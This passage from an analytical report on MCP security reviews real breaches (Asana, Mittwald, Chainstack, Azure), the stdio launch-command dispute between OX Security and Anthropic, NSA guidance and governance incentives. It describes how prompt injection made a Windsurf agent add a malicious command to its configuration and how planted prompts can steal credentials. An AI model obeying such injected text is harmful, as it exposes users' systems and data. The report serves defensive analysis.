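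Lyons notes that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. The missing control was probably a check, on each request, that the caller's organization owned the data. Only Asana could have made that check. A customer with a good gateway and sandbox would have been just as exposed, because the requests for its data would have come from other customers' agents. The bug exposed only data within an MCP user's permissions, so connecting an account with less access would presumably have reduced the exposure.

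A flaw in the MCP server of the German web host Mittwald led to a confirmed attack in autumn 2026. The server let customers use AI assistants to manage their websites and hosting through a platform called mStudio. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. A session token shows that someone has already logged in, so an attacker who has one doesn't need the password.

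*Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker compromised 56 customer projects at the web host Mittwald and went unnoticed for eight days. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools because only seconds passed between some steps. Ordinary scripts are also that fast, and the company gave no other evidence. As of 9 November, it was unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries.

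Mittwald brought in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities. It said it could detect no further activity by the attacker as of 6 November. The server held tokens for many customers in one place, so a single flaw exposed all of them. Tokens that expired quickly and covered only a few operations would have limited the damage, but the flaw itself had to be fixed in the server or the library. The July revision of MCP had removed protocol sessions, but that change doesn't protect other login tokens that a server stores.

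### Missing checks and the specification

Asana's bug provides some support for the protocol view. MCP requires servers to implement proper access controls, and a server that can show one company's tasks to another doesn't meet that requirement. But it is too general to have helped much, because it doesn't specify what the server should compare. A rule that servers must match every record to the verified caller's organization would have given Asana's testers something definite to check.

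The Chainstack breach is a better argument for stricter requirements. Chainstack provides infrastructure for blockchain software. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that an MCP server in the company's development environment required no authentication. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore use it, and it had cluster-admin rights, which normally give full control over a group of machines and the programs running on them.

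An attacker entered through the test environment, then got into parts of production using compromised machine identities (credentials that programs use to authenticate to each other). A VPN key gave the attacker access to the database network. The attacker then queried a production database, and the query may have exposed some customers' names and email addresses.

MCP's optional authorization framework would have refused a caller without a valid token. If the framework had been compulsory, this server's configuration would clearly have violated the protocol, but developers might still have skipped authorization in a test environment, where security often seems less urgent. Giving the server excessive rights was a separate mistake. With fewer rights, it would have been much less useful to the attacker, even without authorization.

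Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) showed that an attacker could take control of the official MCP server for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and steal the Azure credentials it used. The attacker needed network access to the server but no login. Requiring authentication would have blocked attackers without a login, but one with a valid login might still have been able to exploit the underlying flaw.

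Attackers look for exposed servers. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) cites a July report from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks malicious traffic. Over 14 days, one small web host received roughly 200 requests from 49 addresses searching for MCP servers, model interfaces and agent configuration files. Data from one host can't show how common these searches are, but it would be unwise to rely on an open server going unnoticed.

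The specification's checks also may not cover a route that doesn't use MCP. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) records a flaw in a WhatsApp server's bridge, the component that connects it to WhatsApp. Before version 0.2.1, the bridge accepted requests on the local machine without authentication, so a caller could send messages and files without going through MCP. The bridge also didn't check the Host header, a check that helps local programs reject requests that a malicious website sends through the user's browser. MCP similarly requires servers that use its HTTP transport to check the Origin header, but the bridge was not an MCP endpoint, so a server could have followed that rule and still left the bridge exposed.

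None of these accounts traces a breach to one of MCP's more specific mandatory checks, such as the check on a token's audience. This is only weak evidence that those checks work, because Asana published no technical explanation and the cause of the attack on Mittwald was still unclear when the company disclosed it.

### How the controls compare

Published cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often these attacks happen or succeed. Researchers publish the attacks that work, and several of those who found them sell security products. Failed attacks are rarely reported, undetected ones never are, and nobody knows how many agents used the same connections safely. The sample also understates the value of sandboxes, because a case in which an agent reads a key from a disk and uses it directly, without MCP, probably won't appear among MCP incidents.

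The table compares four controls. A protocol check is any check MCP already defines, including its optional authorization. A runtime limit here means a sandbox. A gateway policy applies to calls between the customer's agent and the server or, for Chainstack, to calls reaching the company's own server. Information-flow control at the host would do much better in the GitHub, Azure DevOps and Supabase cases, because it could stop an agent from publishing private data.

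A control is rated "sufficient" if it would have stopped the reported attack, even if it might not stop every variation. These ratings are inferred from the published mechanisms and have not been tested.

Narrower credentials help most because they limit what a misled agent or a thief can do. They don't help when a harmful program needs the permission it abuses, as postmark-mcp did, and they help only a little when the flaw is in the service that should check them.

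| Case | Protocol check | Runtime limit | Narrower credential | Gateway policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | No help: every call was valid | No help: the data left through GitHub | Sufficient: a token for the public repository can't read private ones | Sufficient: one repository per session |
| Azure DevOps | No help: the reviewer's permissions covered every call | No help: the data left through Azure DevOps | Sufficient: access only to the project under review | Sufficient: no calls to pipelines or wikis |
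| Supabase | No help: the developer's connection was valid | No help: the data left through the database | Sufficient: access to tickets but not private tables | Partial: the gateway must interpret each query |
| WhatsApp | No help: MCP doesn't require new approval for a changed description | No help: the data left through WhatsApp | Partial: read-only access stops the leak but also legitimate messages | Partial: a fingerprint catches the changed description, not the hostile message |
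| postmark-mcp | No help: the server could follow MCP and still copy the emails | No help: the permitted email service delivered the copies | No help: the server needed permission to send email | No help: the server added the recipient after the check |
| Asana | Partial: MCP requires access controls but doesn't define them | No help: the fault was on Asana's side | Partial: less data at risk | No help: the requests came from other customers |
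| Mittwald | Partial at best: an audience check helps only if the thief used the tokens at a different service | No help: a customer's sandbox doesn't cover Mittwald's server | Partial: stolen tokens would have permitted less, for less time | No help: the attacker didn't use the customers' gateways |
| Chainstack | Sufficient if adopted: callers would have needed a valid token | Partial: network limits could have made the server harder to reach | Partial: the attacker would have gained less control | Sufficient if it authenticated callers and was the only route |

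## Whether protocol owners or implementers should be responsible

In most of these incidents, the control that would have worked belonged to a service, a host or the credential's issuer. MCP's owners might still have had a duty to require it.

People who agree on where enforcement happens can still disagree about what the specification should require. Some think the people who write the specification and its official SDKs should make safe behaviour compulsory, because thousands of developers inherit their choices. Others think an application's developer should be responsible for its inputs, because only the developer knows which ones to trust. In practice, some of the responsibility falls on users. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points to the specification's principle that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but few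 ordinary users could do that.

### The stdio dispute

With the stdio transport, the host starts each local server with a command from a configuration. For the ledger server, the configuration might contain this:

```
{"command": "python", "args": ["ledger_server.py"]}
```

The SDK passes the command to the operating system, which starts the program, and the client then tries to exchange messages with it. If the program isn't an MCP server, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

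MCP's official SDKs, in every supported programming language, run any command given in the configuration without checking it or warning the developer. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP.

The danger arises when an outsider can influence the command. OX Security ran its own commands on six live platforms. One platform's web page offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted requests containing local launch commands. LangFlow, an AI development tool that IBM owns, let anyone change its MCP configuration without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add a command to the configuration file, and the editor then ran it.

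OX counted more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are weak evidence of how many systems an attacker could take over. An application that always starts the same program is safe from this attack, but its copy of the SDK still adds to the download count. The six platforms are better evidence, as are the ten entries OX lists from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, although one CVE number appears twice. OX also sells a product that detects this pattern.

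OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its root and suggested several ways to do it. Clients could start only servers with a verified manifest, a published description of the server and how to launch it. The SDKs could accept only commands that the developer had approved in advance, or refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on a setting clearly marked as unsafe.

### Anthropic's reply and OX's account of it

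Anthropic declined to change the stdio design. OX's report quotes only one word of the reply, "expected". It paraphrases Anthropic as saying that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for rejecting dangerous input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* repeats this paraphrase.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes a longer statement in which Anthropic told OX that it didn't consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". This seems to be about code editors, where an agent proposes a change to the configuration file and the user can refuse it. It doesn't apply to the web platforms, where the attacker sent a command to another company's server and nobody there had a chance to refuse it.

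Bucknall and colleagues report a broader defence, which is that MCP's trust model assumes configurations are trustworthy, so the host's developer has to protect them. Other companies gave OX similar answers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain said that the application's author should check untrusted input, and FastMCP and Cursor said that the behaviour was by design. flyingpenguin takes this agreement as a sign of shallow thinking about threats. The companies may agree because the answer is right, but they would also have had to do some of the work of a fix, so their agreement isn't strong evidence either way.

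After OX's first report, Anthropic updated the security policy to recommend that developers use stdio adapters "with caution". By July, a summary of Model Context Protocol's security policy included a warning that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious local server can already run any code, because the client has started it. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges is responsible for isolating them.

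### Protocol, SDK or application

The stdio transport is meant to start a program. Cantina, a security firm, quotes the specification's statement that the client launches the server as a subprocess (a program started by another program), so an SDK that does this is following the specification. Without a manifest or something similar, the SDK also can't check whether a program is an MCP server before running it, so it isn't really a separate fault that the command runs even when the connection fails.

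The vulnerability is mainly in the applications, because the danger of a launch command depends on who can write it. The clerk gains no new power by editing the configuration on their own computer, since they could have run the same program directly. But a web platform that takes the command from a visitor lets a stranger run programs on its server. OX labels code that does this "bad practice" in its own example, and every CVE it lists is for a product that uses MCP, not for an official SDK.

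The SDKs are partly to blame too. A developer may not realize that input from a field on a settings page is passed directly to the operating system, and OX found no warning in the SDKs. OX argues that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the problem. According to the project's security policy, many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns that several SDKs share, so it makes sense to look for fixes there. One change to the SDKs, if it worked, would probably take much less work than separate repairs to hundreds of applications.

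OX Security argues that a single change would instantly protect every dependent project, but its suggestions differ a lot in how close they come to that. For example, according to Bucknall and colleagues, requiring manifests would have stopped every existing stdio server from launching until its author published one, and client developers would have had to enforce the rule. Companies with working servers would have had a strong reason to stay on the old SDK.

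A list of permitted commands is easier to introduce but gives weaker protection. The AI development tool Flowise already had one, but OX got around it by using a permitted program to run other commands. The small agent toolkit llmist has a similar list and refuses to start an unlisted command unless the developer marks it as trusted. Its documentation, *MCP Security*, calls the list necessary but not sufficient, because a permitted installer can still fetch a malicious package.

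The setting marked as unsafe would take the least work of the three options. Some developers would turn it on without thinking, but they would at least see the warning, and a reviewer could search the code for the setting. Anthropic's quoted reply doesn't address this option, and it is hard to see a good reason to reject it. The setting wouldn't protect users from a malicious server they chose to install, so OX's advice to run MCP services in a sandbox would still apply.

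Later findings also suggest that most of the flaws are in applications, though not only because their developers lack expertise. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around MCP, many still unfixed. One let the researchers bypass certain authentication checks in an official Amazon Web Services (AWS) server and perform unauthorized operations in a test account. AWS confirmed the flaw in October. Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, attributes the vulnerabilities primarily to how developers implemented MCP, not to the protocol. But even AWS, which has plenty of security engineers, had such a flaw, so telling developers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

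### The NSA's judgement

In guidance published in May 2026, a month after OX's report, the NSA concluded that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The NSA agreed with Anthropic that security currently depends on implementers, but it didn't endorse leaving it to them. It called MCP's design flexible and underspecified, and wanted clearer specifications and robust validation tools as well as better coding.

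The NSA recommends both sandboxing and signed messages. A company can sandbox its own servers without anyone's permission. Signed messages are harder to introduce alone. The NSA would put the signatures inside MCP's JSON, much as AttestMCP does. A company that controls both its client and its server can do this by itself, but a server with thousands of unrelated clients needs a common format.

The NSA wrote its advice mostly for organizations that use MCP, so it concentrated on what they could do themselves. The advice also predates the July revision, which changed some of the details the NSA criticized.

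### Duties after the July revision

Critics of the July revision argue that it increased the protocol's reliance on implementers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that removing sessions moved enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. A gateway now has to inspect every call, not only the start of a session. A server has to check the identifiers that clients send back and tie each long-running task to a verified user. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarizes a similar argument from Akamai. Akamai adds that attackers could gain privileges by putting false values in the new `_meta` field, and that copying sensitive arguments into HTTP headers could expose them.

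Most of these duties aren't new. Before the revision, the NSA observed that MCP left implementers to decide how to link a session to an identity. Developers who relied on the session alone were therefore relying on something MCP had never guaranteed. The revision makes the implementer's duties more explicit, because servers can no longer assume that two requests on one connection are related.

Kale also warns that an identifier planted or read through prompt injection "is a valid credential", but that is true only if the server treats it as one. The specification advises servers that authenticate their callers to check authorization on every call, and a server that does so will reject an identifier stolen from another user. This check won't stop a misled agent acting for the rightful user, but sessions didn't either.

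Some duties are new. The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply an interactive web page for the host to display. If an attacker can store a script through one of the server's tools, the script may run when another user opens the page. The host shows the page in a sandboxed frame, which limits the damage, but the host's developer now has to implement that frame correctly.

The revision also makes some duties easier to meet, such as checking calls at a gateway. Client registration is an earlier example. The first method, Dynamic Client Registration, required server developers to implement a difficult standard that many didn't understand well. Bucknall and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that 96.6% of the servers they tested had a flaw in it. In November 2025, the maintainers started moving to Client ID Metadata Documents, which give server developers fewer chances to make mistakes.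 They kept the old method as a fallback for compatibility, so the flawed servers didn't have to change.

The revision also requires less than some descriptions suggest. SC Media reports that it mandates OAuth 2.1, but a server can still conform without any authorization. New rules also don't change servers that stay on an old revision, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, raises the concern that older servers haven't kept up. Kale reports that all four of the project's top-tier SDKs supported the new revision by the end of the first day. The SDKs can evidently change much faster than the servers already built with them.

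### How optional security fared on the internet

The internet's older protocols had a similar problem, and their history suggests that making security available doesn't lead many people to use it. Bucknall and colleagues give four examples:

| Standard | Purpose | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, 2000 | Encrypts web traffic | Half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017 |
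| IPv6, 1998 | Replaces the older system of internet addresses | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC, 2005 | Adds signatures to the directory that turns domain names into addresses | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Helps networks verify who may announce a route to an address | About 50%, reached only recently |

The technology worked in each case. Website owners avoided HTTPS because certificates were expensive and difficult to install, and visitors could use the site without it. The main early exception was online payments, where the card industry required encryption.

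Three changes finally made HTTPS normal. Let's Encrypt, a certificate service, made certificates cheap and easy to install. Browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

DNSSEC spread more slowly, partly because each adopter gains little until many others adopt it too. MCP's security features probably also differ in how much their benefits depend on adoption by others. A company that adds authorization to its payment server protects its own money immediately, even if no other server changes, but it gains little from signing the server's messages until hosts verify signatures. Signed messages are therefore likely to spread more slowly than authorization.

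The comparison has limits. Bucknall and colleagues say they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that MCP already has one. MCP is also growing much faster than the internet did. It had more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months, while the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected machines. That leaves less time to fix mistakes before many people depend on the protocol. A government could require encryption because the technology was already developed, but nobody can yet require a model that never obeys injected text.

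### Who would pay and what each option can compel

Security also depends on incentives, so it matters who pays for a control and who can refuse to adopt it. Each of the main options has a different answer:

| Option | Who bears most of the cost | Whom it can compel | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory rule in the specification | Developers of servers and hosts | Anyone who wants to claim conformity | Software on older revisions, and developers who ignore the rule |
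| Safe default in the official SDKs | SDK maintainers, and developers whose programs need an exception | Developers who update and keep the default | Developers who turn it off or write their own code |
| Conformance test | Whoever writes and runs the test, and developers who fail it | Nobody, unless a host, customer or registry requires a pass | Servers that change after the test, and faults it doesn't cover |
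| Registry check | The registry's operator, and publishers who wait for review | Publishers who want a listing | Private servers and those that users install from elsewhere |
| Requirement from a host or large customer | The host or customer, which loses access to some servers | Server owners who want its business | Servers that don't need its business |

Compulsory rules work best when they are specific. For example, a developer can tell what the ban on token passthrough forbids, and a tester can look for violations. A similarly specific rule on launch commands might forbid a host from starting a local server with a command that a remote user or a model supplied, unless someone with authority over the machine had approved the command. This rule would have covered the web platforms in OX's report without breaking ordinary local servers, though somebody would still have had to detect the hosts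 that ignored it.

Safe defaults need the least effort from developers. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that the remaining gaps will close only if the ecosystem's defaults are deliberately changed. SDK defaults work well against mistakes that many applications share, such as passing unchecked input to the launcher, but they help little with rules that depend on a company's own data. An SDK doesn't have the company's list of approved suppliers, so the payment server's developer would still have to write the check on the account number.

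A conformance test could send a server a token with the wrong audience, or a header that doesn't match the body, and record whether the server refuses. Zhou and colleagues' tests of live servers suggest that an outsider can check at least some of this. Testing whether a server enforces sensible limits on payments is much harder, because MCP doesn't define them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automated tools for scanning and certifying servers, much as Let's Encrypt made certificates easy to get. A pass would apply only to the version tested, which is a serious weakness given that postmark-mcp released 15 harmless versions before a malicious one.

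Registries may protect users less than they assume. OX got a test entry imitating a malicious server into nine of the 11 registries it tried. MCP's official registry lets the community report problem entries, but its maintainers have put off source-code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions until later versions. Stricter checks would help people who search a registry for a server, but they wouldn't cover the servers that companies build for their own use. Hen says that almost every company now has one.

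Hosts and large customers can refuse a connection, which the specification can't do. Bucknall and colleagues propose that SDKs warn users about unverified servers and that large companies or government agencies require certification for critical ones. The host is probably MCP's closest counterpart to the browser, since it deals directly with the user and chooses which servers to accept. There are far fewer major hosts than servers, so a handful of companies could put pressure on thousands of server owners. But about 40% of the remote servers that Zhou and colleagues probed had no authentication, and a host that refused them might well have lost users to a less strict competitor. A common, compulsory rule would reduce that disadvantage, so combining it with refusal by hosts would work better than either alone.

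The choice also depends on who controls the specification. MCP's two lead maintainers have ultimate authority and hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. According to Bucknall and colleagues, everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of these companies make hosts, so a strict rule would place part of the burden of compliance on the maintainers' own employers. Contributors cannot remove the maintainers, whereas at the IETF a randomly chosen committee of contributors can remove most leaders.

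Bucknall and colleagues don't allege abuse, and they note that concentrated authority could make it easier to impose security requirements. The stdio dispute is a reason for some caution, though. The Linux Foundation has governed MCP since December 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* points out that Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs in April, when it declined to change them.
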